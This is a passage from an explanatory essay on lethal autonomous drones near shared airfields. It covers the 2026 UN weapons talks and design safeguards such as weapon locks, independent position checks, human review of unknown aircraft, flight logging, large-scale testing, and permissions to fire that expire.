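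International rules on autonomous weapons are further away. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, decide by consensus at its conferences. At a meeting in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported, citing Reuters.

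Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome of the UN talks a significant achievement, while campaigners quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* saw it as another two-year delay. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. Under such a treaty, a drone that attacks other aircraft might be restricted, or prohibited if its behaviour in crowded airspace were too unpredictable. For now, no treaty specifically governs the choice between approval, a veto and preset limits, so most of the protection has to come from national rules and the aircraft's design.

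### Limits built into the aircraft

One useful limit is to keep the software that predicts flight paths separate from the software that releases weapons. If an aircraft misses its expected turn near an airfield, the drone should move away, but it should not become more likely to fire. Otherwise the software could treat a student pilot's mistake as evidence of an attack.

Complete separation would discard useful information, though, because a landing clearance or a normal approach is often the best sign that an aircraft is harmless. The system could treat a forecast of an ordinary landing as a reason not to fire, without ever treating a failed forecast as a reason to fire. An attacker could exploit this rule by imitating an airliner's approach to delay a response, so the forecast should not be able to block a warning to people on the ground.

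A stricter rule would allow drones near shared airfields to take only evasive action. The strongest reason for it is that so few aircraft there are hostile that, even after human review, only about 2% of hostile labels in the airfield example were right. A drone under this rule could not shoot back at a real attacker, and the air force would occasionally lose a drone. The airfield would need other defences, because an enemy may choose to attack while drones are landing, as the militants at Tower 22 may have done. But the people running those defences can use the control tower and ground radar to check what they are shooting at.

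To enforce such a rule, designers can lock the weapons based on the drone's location and phase of flight. If the lock relied only on satellite navigation, a spoofed signal could release it while the drone was still at the airfield. Requiring a second, independent check, such as a position fix from ground radar, would be safer. Suppose each check wrongly permits firing once in 1,000 flights and wrongly forbids it just as often. If the errors are independent and both checks must permit firing before the weapons unlock, the weapons would wrongly unlock once in a million flights. But they would also stay locked when needed about twice in 1,000 flights, double the rate with one check.

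The software should also be able to label an aircraft "unknown", but a person then has to review each case. If an airfield handles 500 flights a day and the software labels a fifth of them unknown, reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than three hours a day. Operators under that pressure may start to dismiss the label without checking. The drone should therefore keep its distance from an unknown aircraft without waiting for a person.

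Investigators could check the Vincennes crew's memories against the ship's measurements only because its Aegis system had recorded those measurements. A drone should keep a similar record, including its sensor data, each label it gave an aircraft and the label's probability, the software version, and what the operator saw and did. Storage is cheap, but an enemy who recovers a crashed drone could learn from the log how the software recognises threats. Encryption reduces that risk. Transmitting a short summary during the flight would preserve some evidence if the drone is lost, but the signal could reveal the drone's position.

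Testing is probably the most demanding limit. The false-alarm test described earlier requires roughly 600,000 harmless flights. One airfield with 500 flights a day would take 1,200 days to supply them, and 20 similar airfields would take 60 days. The software could label this traffic from the ground, with no weapon attached. A major update might require repeating the test, although developers could run the new version on recorded traffic first.

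The test should include airports and aircraft types that the developers did not use in training. A day of recorded airline traffic would have revealed that the airliners in the Indian classifier's simulated data were unrealistically slow. But even a very large test on harmless traffic would not measure how many real attackers the software would miss, so a good result should not be a reason to unlock the weapons.

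### When a drone might act alone

The best argument for letting drones act independently is that an enemy can cut their link to the operator. CSIS points out that most of today's drones depend on continuous contact with an operator, and that jamming, terrain or distance can make them useless. If a drone always needs an operator's approval to fire, an enemy with a strong jammer can prevent it from firing. CSIS also argues that delaying autonomy is risky, because Russia is learning from the autonomous drones it already uses in Ukraine.

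Some engagements are also too short for a person to decide whether to fire, for example when the drone's radar detects the other jet late. In a war zone without civil flights, where many approaching aircraft are missiles or drones with nobody aboard, letting the drone fire on its own within narrow preset limits could save the people it is protecting. Crewed warships already have automatic modes that defend against missiles at the last moment, for much the same reason.

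Those conditions rarely hold near a shared airfield, where attacks are rare, most of the traffic carries people, and ordinary landings can look threatening. It is also easier to gain time there, because the drone can usually turn away and an air force can station people with better sensors nearby. The argument from speed therefore supports automatic avoidance but gives little support to automatic firing.

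The hardest case is a drone that has permission to act alone over a combat zone and then loses contact on the way home. Nobody can withdraw the permission, and the drone is heading towards airliners and friendly fighters. The permission should expire automatically after a set time or when the drone leaves a set area, whichever comes first. If the drone cannot reliably determine the time or its position, it should keep its weapons locked and continue to avoid other aircraft.
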